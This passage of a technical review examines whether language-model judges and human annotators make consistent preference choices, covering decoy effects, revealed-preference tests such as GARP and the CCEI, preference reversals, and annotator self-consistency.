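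Sen's objection also applies to some results reported as violations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey asking how important family is. With "not at all important" among the answers, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the model might give them 75% and 15%. The log-odds of "very important" over "not very important" fall by 0.88, even though the removed answer had little probability. But removing it makes "not very important" the lowest rating available. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), removing the correct option from a list changed how models ranked the others more than removing a wrong option did. Since a correct answer can expose errors in the others, that result fits Sen's objection as well as it fits incoherence.

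### Portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either. Because both original portfolios dominate it, it should not favor one over the other. The researchers turned each shift in log-odds into an index:

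index = 2 / (1 + exp(size of the shift))

The index is 1 if the added option does not change the log-odds. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, a shift of about 2.7, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, a shift of about 0.16. GPT-4o scored 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.503. Every model scored lower on this test than on transitivity, where the lowest score was 0.857.

Eleven of the 12 models scored lower on another axiom than on IIA, although Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest. The test of that other axiom used the same portfolio for both options, so the models should have given each label half of the probability.

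The index also exaggerates the problem for decisive models. If a model's probability of choosing A over B rises from 99% to 99.9%, the log-odds move by 2.3 and the index falls to 0.18, yet the choice changes less than once in a hundred trials. Buchanan and Foster separately estimated how strongly each model's log-odds respond to a given difference in value. Ranking the seven open-weight models by this estimate reverses their ranking on IIA, except for one neighboring pair. A low score may therefore reflect decisiveness as much as incoherence. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ordering of portfolios stays fairly stable and that the instability appears only when a model is nearly indifferent between options.

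### Labels for short texts

In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a hosted decision model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. Jev chose the right label for a short text, such as a customer's message to a bank, from a list. A was the correct label, and B was the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. The researchers measured shifts only on texts where both labels had at least a 5% probability, about a quarter of the total.

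The table gives results for two sets of customer requests. The typical shift is the root mean square after correcting for noise, and a positive average shift favors the correct label.

| Added label | Typical shift, banking | Typical shift, general requests | Average shift, both sets | Probability of the added label, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject ("far") | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
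| Random, from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label (clone) | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

Adding a clone of the wrong label caused the largest shift, but most of that shift is reasonable. Before the clone was added, the correct label had a 65.6% probability. Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%, because the wrong label now appears twice. The correct label kept 64.0%, close to what elimination by aspects predicts. The clone took about a third of the wrong label's probability rather than half, so Jev treated it as a partial substitute.

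The far label is more troubling. It received almost no probability and gave Jev no information about the text, yet it typically moved the log-odds by at least 0.20, enough to turn a 70% preference into 66% or 74%. On the banking texts, it changed the top choice in 5.6% of cases, compared with 1.0% for identical repeats. The average shift was only 0.05 because most of the shifts cancelled in opposite directions, so a tester who looked only at the average would have missed them.

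A labeler that passes Luce's test is not necessarily a better one. Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev 4B, a model that scores each label separately. It nearly passed, with shifts of at most 0.03, so it made the mistake that Luce's rule requires, in which the paraphrase of the wrong label takes probability from the correct one. When the researchers lengthened the list from 2 labels to 255, mostly from unrelated subjects, Kev's accuracy on a sample of the close cases fell from 75% to 58%, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all of its shifts but lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

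### Decoys for people and models

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) first documented the attraction effect, in choices between consumer products. As *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the method, one group chooses between two comparable products, while another group also sees a decoy that is worse in every respect than one of the two but not the other. The decoy raised the share of the product that dominated it, which violates regularity.

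In later experiments, the effect appeared when numbers described the products, such as a score for durability, but usually not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room partly from a photo. The evidence is mixed, however. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites two failed replications from 2014 and a reply from Huber and colleagues that the effect returns when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. It also cites a hiring experiment in which people watched candidates on video, without any numbers, and still showed the effect.

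Annotators usually judge a chatbot answer by reading it, which is more like tasting a drink than comparing two columns of scores. The attraction effect may therefore be weak in ordinary labeling and stronger when the labeling form shows a numerical rating for each answer on each criterion.

Valkanova and Yordanov's own experiment used the numerical format. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date, to act as recruiters. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had six and three, respectively. The decoy had two and five, which is worse than the first candidate on both counts but better than the second on patient care. They presented the candidates in every order and repeated the test for six occupations.

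The decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate who dominated it, except when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer. In that case, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the favored candidate. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect, for example when the third candidate had one year of experience in one skill and eight in the other.

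A decoy that was worse than both candidates had little influence, which seems to contradict the large shifts for dominated portfolios. The different measures may explain this. Valkanova and Yordanov report changes in probability, which are small when a model's choice is already nearly certain, while Buchanan and Foster report changes in log-odds, which can still be large in such cases.

### Chatbot answers and other text

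None of the experiments on portfolios, labels, candidates and products asked anyone to judge a text answer. For human judges, one of the closest substitutes is *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018), which studied crowdworkers judging whether documents were relevant to a search. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) reports that Eickhoff found a decoy effect, in which workers' judgments depended on the other documents they had seen.

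*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compared judge models' ratings of the same answer with and without "peer context". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the peers were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and a sixth judge's ratings barely changed. This shows that context can change a judge's rating of an answer, but it does not test IIA. If the context raises or lowers every answer's rating equally, the preference between any two answers stays the same.

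Bakshi and colleagues ran the most direct test on chatbot answers. They began with 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, where each voter sees two answers. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that named a winner, while their results against other chatbots implied only 60.3%. In votes between two versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were on average 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry scores predicted. One explanation is that voters comparing nearly alike answers decide on the few details that differ. A standard model of this pattern, the nested logit, also predicts that a near-copy added to a menu will take votes mainly from the option it copies, but votes on pairs cannot test that prediction.

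The researchers therefore had eight models answer 200 prompts and asked four judge models to pick the best of two or three answers, which produced 138,400 judgments. Each menu of three contained answers from a chatbot, an unrelated outsider, and either the chatbot's sibling or another unrelated model of similar strength. The log-odds of judges choosing the outsider over the first chatbot were 0.10 higher on average when the third answer came from the sibling than when it came from the other unrelated model (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). If the siblings had been perfect substitutes and all the answers equally strong, the difference would have been 0.69.

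These figures pool choices over all the prompts, and pooling can create a shift even if the judge obeys Luce's rule on every prompt. Suppose two siblings do well on the same prompts. On half of the prompts, a judge is three times as likely to choose a given sibling as the outsider, and on the other half only a third as likely. With both siblings on the menu, the outsider wins 37% of the time and each sibling 31%. If an unrelated model that is equally strong overall but does well on different prompts replaces one sibling, the outsider and the remaining sibling win 34% each. The pooled log-odds of the outsider against that sibling differ by 0.17 between the two menus. Varied prompts have the same effect as varied people in the example of dogs and cats.

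When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was 0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, clearly above zero. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5, it was slightly negative, with intervals that include zero. The within-prompt figures are the relevant ones for preference labels because these labels compare answers to the same prompt. Near-copies seem to have a small effect on some judges and no clear effect on others. The experiment did not test dominated decoys or extreme answers.

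The closest test on people comparing chatbot answers uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. The answers came from 21 models from late 2023, chosen at random for each conversation. Bakshi and colleagues treated the highest-rated answer as the person's choice. They tested whether an unrelated model did better against a chatbot when a model related to that chatbot was also on the screen. When the related models were two versions of the same model, the unrelated model's log-odds of beating the chatbot rose by 0.17, but the interval (−0.06 to 0.39) includes zero. The shift was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69), and there was almost none for models of different sizes or generations from the same laboratory.

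PRISM compares different conversations, so it cannot show whether any individual changed a preference when a third answer appeared. Its participants also rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 instead of choosing the best one. People who rate answers one at a time may compare them less closely, so the effect could be larger for annotators who choose the best answer from a list.

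## Testing revealed-preference consistency

Adding a third answer to a pair tests whether choices from the two menus are consistent. Economists who study shopping face a harder problem, because prices change and a household may never see the same menu twice. They use the axioms of revealed preference to test whether a single utility function could explain all of a household's recorded purchases.

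### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a day on tea and coffee. On Monday, tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and the shopper buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. On Tuesday, tea costs $2 and coffee $1, and the shopper buys 4 teas and 2 coffees.

| | Cost of 2 teas and 4 coffees | Cost of 4 teas and 2 coffees |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's prices | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Tuesday's prices | $8 | $10 (bought) |

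On Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had $2 left for more of either drink. Anyone who prefers more to less must therefore like Monday's bundle strictly better. Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite, so no utility function can explain both.

One bundle is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. The preference is strict if the other cost less. Three axioms restrict these comparisons:

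- The weak axiom (WARP) forbids two different bundles from each being directly revealed preferred to the other.
- The strong axiom (SARP) also forbids longer cycles, such as circular triads.
- The generalized axiom (GARP) forbids only cycles with at least one strict step, so a shopper who finds two equally expensive bundles equally good may buy either.

The tea and coffee purchases violate all three. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that WARP can miss intransitive preferences in purchases too. But *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that WARP and SARP are equivalent when there are only two goods. Any longer cycle then comes with a direct contradiction between two purchases, so an experiment with two goods cannot test transitivity separately.

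### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the theorem connecting these axioms to utility. In the theorem's modern form, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) stresses that GARP is sufficient as well as necessary, so once a chooser has passed it, no further test of the same data can rule out utility maximization.

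The theorem also gives a way to check. The tester looks for a utility u and a positive weight λ for each purchase such that, for every two purchases s and t,

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − amount spent on t)

In the example, the other day's bundle would have cost $2 less each day than the one the shopper bought. The condition requires Tuesday's utility to be below Monday's by at least 2λ(Monday), and Monday's to be below Tuesday's by at least 2λ(Tuesday). These cannot both be true. When numbers that satisfy the condition exist, many different utility functions usually fit, so passing the test does not show what the chooser values.

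### Measuring the size of a violation

A set of choices either satisfies GARP or doesn't, and one careless purchase can violate it. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are by shrinking every budget by the same factor, e. A bundle then counts as a rejected alternative only if it cost at most e times the amount spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear.

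In the tea and coffee example, setting e = 0.9 reduces the shopper's budget for comparison from $10 to $9. The $8 alternatives are still affordable, so the contradiction remains. It disappears once the budget shrinks to $8, so the CCEI is 0.8. Roughly, the shopper wasted up to 20% of the money.

A cycle disappears as soon as its weakest step does, so the CCEI can understate the waste in the other steps. If Tuesday's bundle had cost $9.90 on Monday instead of $8, the CCEI would be 0.99, even though Tuesday's purchase would still appear to waste 20%.

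The CCEI can equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose that on Wednesday both drinks cost $1 and the shopper spends $8 on 6 teas and 2 coffees. Monday's bundle would have cost $6, so Wednesday's choice implies that Wednesday's bundle is strictly better. But Wednesday's bundle would have cost exactly $10 on Monday, so Monday's choice implies that Monday's bundle is at least as good. The two purchases violate GARP, but shrinking Monday's budget even slightly removes the conflict. Andrews proves that such cases have zero probability if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the chooser always spends the whole budget.

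*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) argues that a chooser whose preferences become less stable does not necessarily get a lower score on the index. The score also depends on which budgets the chooser faced, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

### How often random choices pass

Suppose a random chooser picks a point on each of the two budget lines in the example, with every point equally likely. The choices contradict each other only if each falls on the part of its line that was also affordable on the other day. That part is a third of each line, so the chance of a violation is 1/9, and a random chooser would pass this test about 89% of the time.

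The test is even weaker when the budgets barely cross. If the shopper had $19 on Tuesday instead of $10, Monday's line would lie almost entirely inside Tuesday's budget, and random choices would violate GARP less than 2% of the time. If one budget contained the other, no choices could violate it.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed the standard remedy of simulating random choosers on the same budgets and reporting how many fail. Their failure rate rises quickly as budgets are added, because any pair of choices can conflict and 25 choices form 300 pairs. In Chen's experiment, which used 25 randomly priced budgets, 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. A tester should also publish the simulated scores, since a CCEI of 0.9 is impressive only if random choosers rarely reach it.

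A random benchmark does not detect a chooser who follows a fixed rule. Someone who always spends half the budget on each of two goods, whatever the goods are, passes GARP every time, because those purchases maximize the quantity of one good multiplied by the quantity of the other.

### Budgets for labelers

Labelers do not buy bundles and chatbot answers have no prices, so a tester has to find substitutes for both to apply these axioms to labelers.

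One way to test consistency is to ask the labeler to divide points among qualities. The tester might offer 100 points to divide between making a chatbot more accurate and making it more concise, and change the exchange rates from one question to the next. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) then apply without modification. But the labeler states priorities without judging any answers, and the assumption that more is better may fail, since an answer can be too concise.

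Another is to show overlapping menus of real answers. Choosing an answer from a menu reveals a preference for it over everything else on the menu. Suppose a labeler makes these choices:

| Menu | Choice | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A over B and C |
| B, C, D | B | B over C and D |
| A, D, E | D | D over A and E |

No two of these choices contradict each other, so they satisfy WARP, but together they form the cycle A over B, B over D, and D over A, which violates SARP. The CCEI can't be computed without prices, because there is no budget to shrink. The tester can instead find the smallest number of choices that must be discarded to make the rest consistent, which is one in this example. The earlier caution about menus still applies, because the labeler may learn something new about the other answers from an added one.

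The tester can also ask logically equivalent questions in different formats, for example by having a judge score two answers separately and then choose between them. This substitute is closest to what labelers do.

### GPT-3.5 and people

Chen and colleagues ran the first budget test on a language model. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and gave it four sets of 25 tasks. In each task, it divided 100 points between two goods. Depending on the set, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set 100 times at temperature zero and gave the same tasks to a representative sample of Americans.

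They then changed the format in two ways. The first restated the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged. The second replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options. The table shows average CCEI scores.

| Goods | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5, restated prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
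| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT-3.5 scored higher than the people in this experiment and well above the average of 0.918 in earlier human studies. Between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs had no violations. Both changes of format lowered GPT-3.5's scores more than people's scores.

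The high scores are less impressive than they look, because GPT-3.5 may have applied one rule for splitting points, whatever the points bought. Such a rule would satisfy GARP without showing any preference between meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues estimated the preferences behind the choices and found that GPT-3.5 gave the two goods almost exactly equal weight in all four domains (0.50 to 0.51) and responded to price in nearly the same way in each. People, by contrast, gave their own payoff a weight of 0.735 when dividing money with a stranger.

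The results for 11 options matter most for labeling, because labelers choose from lists. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to pick the first or last option when the format was unfamiliar. If so, position bias caused part of the drop in consistency.

### Later models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave similar budgets to four more models.

| Chooser | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, social |
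|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, range across earlier experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

The lowest human average for risk, 0.881, matches the average for Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi and colleagues, 2014), the study from which Chen's team took its 25 random prices. The gap between 0.881 and 0.980 is as wide as most of the gaps between people and models, so whether a model counts as "more rational than people" depends heavily on which people and budgets the tester picks.

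These models score so close to 1 that the two-good test can hardly distinguish them. Andrews recommends testing with more goods and more budgets, which is cheap to do with models. Andrews also recommends keeping the model's assigned role fixed within each test, citing a 2025 experiment in which assigning roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

Work on newer models has mostly tested other axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and the independence axiom more often when they reasoned before answering. Buchanan and Foster found that their 12 models almost always rejected a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than an alternative. All 12 were risk-averse to different degrees, so models can be about equally coherent and still recommend different portfolios.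 Neither study used budgets, so it is uncertain whether the newest models would also score near 1 on GARP.

### Moral opinions with prices

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) applied GARP to opinions. In October 2024, 39 models rated their agreement with five moral statements from 0 to 5. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. After one unrestricted round, each model faced 160 rounds that limited which combinations of ratings it could give.

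The limits work like budgets. In one round, each point of agreement with the first statement might use 2 units and each point of agreement with the others 1, from a budget of 12. In another round, disagreement with some of the statements uses units instead. This variation accounts for the fact that more agreement is not always better, since a model whose ideal rating is 3 must sometimes use units to move up towards it and sometimes to move down. In each round, the model chose from 100 randomly drawn combinations of ratings that used the budget exactly.

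The scores were very low. The highest CCEI was 0.417, from a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Seror cautions that the design lowers the scores, because the 100 options may not include the one a consistent chooser would want. He therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated random choosers facing the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of their random choosers, and two of these scored higher than 99%.

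A raw CCEI has to be compared with the scores of random choosers on the same lists. Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-4o both scored 0.333. About 4.5% of random choosers scored at least that high on Llama's lists, compared with 30% on GPT-4o's, so only Llama passed.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Seror's conclusion that the seven models behave as if they had approximately stable moral preferences. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, so seven passes suggest that some models' choices have real structure. But no single model's result remains significant after correcting for 39 tests. The seven models' estimated ideal ratings also lie between 2.2 and 3.1, near the middle of the scale, which is roughly where random choices would average. Llama 3.2 1B rated all five statements 0 in the free round, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

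### Preference reversals

All the studies above check for consistency within a single format. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found an inconsistency that appears only when the format changes. They showed people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

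Someone who values the riskier of two bets at $12 and the safer one at $9 should not choose the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain such reversals by proposing that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. Random errors would also cause some reversals, but in both directions, and the reversals in these experiments mostly went one way.

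A test that uses only prices or only choices can miss a preference reversal. If a person gives each bet one fixed price, the prices always form a transitive ranking, and the person's choices may be transitive too. The contradiction appears only when the tester compares the two rankings.

### Stated payments

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on six models. Each model read a description of a person's tastes and answered two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

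Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $400 for flight X, listed at $300, and up to $450 for flight Y, listed at $320. Flight X would leave the traveler $100 better off, and flight Y $130. When asked what change in Y's price would make the flights equally attractive, the model should therefore answer that Y could cost $30 more. If it answers that Y must cost $20 less, that answer favors X, while its earlier estimates favor Y.

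Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the averages, so random variation between runs could not explain a large discrepancy. They also found the item values that best fitted each model's answers and measured the remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last two columns of the table cover 48 comparisons between the two types of question.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Significant disagreements | Clear reversals |
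|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

No model's answers fitted a single utility function. For five of the models, the test rejected a common utility in all nine combinations of domain and personal description, and for Qwen it did so in four. Qwen's answers probably varied so much between runs that the test missed some discrepancies. Its lower count is not a sign of greater consistency, because it had the largest errors on both hotels and flights.

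The large errors for hotels do not prove that models reason worse about hotels. The hotel questions covered only three rooms at various prices, so three values had to account for 23 average answers per description. The flight questions covered 19 flights, so the fit had many more values to adjust and could absorb more inconsistency.

The models were more consistent within one type of question. Ford and colleagues compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through a third offer. The disagreements between the direct answer and the sum were usually smaller, and at most 4 of 96 comparisons were clear reversals.

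The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to someone at every price, which may not hold for a person whose rent takes up most of their income. It used only one wording for each type of question. It also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether models are less consistent than people. Clear reversals were fairly rare, at 2% to 13% of comparisons, so a system that only has to identify the better offer would go wrong much less often than one that relies on the dollar amounts.

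### Scores and pairwise choices

The same problem arises when developers use a judge model both to score single answers and to choose between two. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared the two formats for the 13 judges in its SAGE test suite. Each judge scored every answer twice. The researchers averaged the two scores and checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the pairwise comparison.

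| Judge | Agreement, easy set | Agreement, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 78% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 53% | 20% |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement on both sets. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest on the easy set and DeepSeek-V3 the lowest on the hard set.

The low figures probably arise because similar answers often get the same score, and the check counts a tie followed by a choice as a disagreement. They do not mean that judges usually reverse their preferences. Without ties, a judge whose scores had nothing to do with its choices would still agree with itself half the time, so 20% would require the two formats to oppose each other systematically. A tie loses detail, which is much less serious than a reversal.

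Ties may also explain why judges rank differently on agreement between formats than on order and transitivity. On the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge in pairwise comparison, ranked eighth in agreement between formats, while Llama-3.1-8B, the least consistent, ranked third. A judge that uses more of the scoring scale will have fewer ties and so a higher agreement rate, even if its scores are no better.

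The researchers suggest that judges have a poorly calibrated internal scale when they score one answer alone, while a comparison gives them a concrete reference. The agreement rates cannot confirm this because they do not show which format caused the disagreement.

A better test would have the judge score each answer several times and compare each pair several times in both orders. The tester would count a pair as a reversal only if the scores clearly favor one answer and the choices clearly favor the other, and would report ties separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment is a reason to check the direction of the reversals as well. If the longer answer gets the higher score but loses the direct comparison in most reversals, the judge gives length different weight in the two formats. If reversals are equally common in both directions, length does not explain them.

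## Comparing human annotators with judge models

Recent judge models probably give contradictory labels less often than human annotators do. But the published figures for people and for models usually measure different things, and some of the most quotable figures are little help in comparing their consistency.

### SAGE's human baseline

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduced the SAGE test suite, also tested people with it. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions. Their pair instability was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set. Placed among the 13 judge models, the students would rank eighth on the easy set and fourth on the hard set.

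That ranking is misleading because the researchers compared each model with itself but compared students with one another. They gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that no student could remember an earlier verdict.

Suppose a student picks X with probability p when X comes first and q when it comes second, and that p and q vary from student to student. If every comparison has a winner, giving the two orders to two random students instead of one raises the expected flip rate by

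2 × the covariance of p and q across students

Students who prefer X when it appears first usually prefer it when it appears second too, so the covariance is positive and the human figure is too high. In the extreme case, half of the students always pick X and the other half always pick Y. Each student then has a flip rate of zero, but two random students disagree about half the time.

Differences in taste could account for all of the students' measured instability on the hard set. The paper cites two earlier datasets in which annotators disagreed on 34% and 37% of pairs. Perfectly stable students who disagreed that often would score about 0.35, slightly above the observed 0.332. The earlier datasets contain different pairs, so this doesn't show that the students were stable, but it does show that the score can't distinguish instability from differences in taste.

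The students' total-order violation has the same problem. It was 6.523 on the hard set, and unstable pairs account for at least 15 × 0.332 = 4.98 of that. The remaining 1.54 is 24% of the total, compared with at most 11% for any model. The students therefore seem more prone to cycles than the models, but each question's verdicts came from several students, so Condorcet's paradox may explain the difference.

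### The same person twice

Studies find higher agreement between one person's repeated ratings than between two people's ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the original ratings. Ratings by two different annotators were that close in 78% to 84% of cases.

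*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) found a similar gap when people labeled techniques of social influence in text. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Annotators averaged 0.442 with their own earlier labels and 0.319 to 0.327 with each other. Neither of these tasks involved stating a preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. The ten preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight, although 75 cases are too few to establish that difference. The form also offered "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than to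 the other answer.

Recent judge models usually give the same verdict on more than 68% of pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which used pairs of research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent on at least 89.0% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 on at least 80.3%. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested 11 judges on 500 comparisons of research proposals. Ten were consistent on 70.6% to 92.5% of pairs, and the other, GPT-4o, on 45.0%.

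Based on these figures, good judge models seem likely to be steadier than people, but the tests differ in almost every respect. The people waited three days and judged answers to their own questions, some of which drew on their personal history. The judge models compared research proposals, and no time passed for them between the two verdicts. Their figures also ranged from 45.0% to 92.5%, so whether a judge model is steadier than people depends on which one the tester picks.

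### Scores for the same or similar items

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for human inconsistency in PRISM's ratings of chatbot answers and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. It used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. It counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

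Both rates include differences that may be sensible. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, an annotator gave different scores to different answers, which may simply reflect a preference. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gives a rate of 54.9%.

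The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. One of the researchers judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, so someone who scored it 20 points higher was correct, but the 35.7% includes their scores as inconsistent. In the three equivalent pairs, which are better evidence, 29.2% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

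Exact repeats would be the cleanest test. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences the person made up on the spot. They attributed four of the other five to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. They based these classifications on their own reading of the content, since nobody asked the annotators. The 44 cases also can't show how often people score exact repeats inconsistently, because the researchers selected them for having different scores and don't report how many exact repeats had similar ones.

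In the paper's most striking result, dropping inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This result relies on another measure of inconsistency, which compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random sets of that person's scores. By this measure, someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme would look inconsistent.

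The flips come from simulated panels of five annotators. Excluding the less consistent half of the annotators changed the majority label for 17 prompts, while excluding the more consistent half changed it for 11. Some labels would probably change whichever half the researchers dropped, and the paper does not report the result of dropping a random half. The more consistent annotators also scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average, so filtering by consistency makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy.

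### Monitoring annotators with duplicates

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose *self-consistency monitoring*, in which a company secretly repeats some pairs while annotators work and counts how often each annotator gives the same label again. The usual alternative is to have an expert relabel a sample, but an expert and a careful annotator can disagree because their tastes differ. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four preference datasets, a reliable expert check would take 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even if the expert knew exactly how the whole population would vote.

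Their model assumes that an annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Even when paying attention, the annotator guesses on the repeat with probability δ. The chance that the two labels agree is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, an annotator who always pays attention repeats 95% of labels, and one who pays attention to 80% of pairs repeats 86%. By the usual approximation, telling these two apart takes about 90 duplicates. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 duplicates per annotator, which is too few for this purpose because, with 20, the margin of error around 86% is about 15 points either way.

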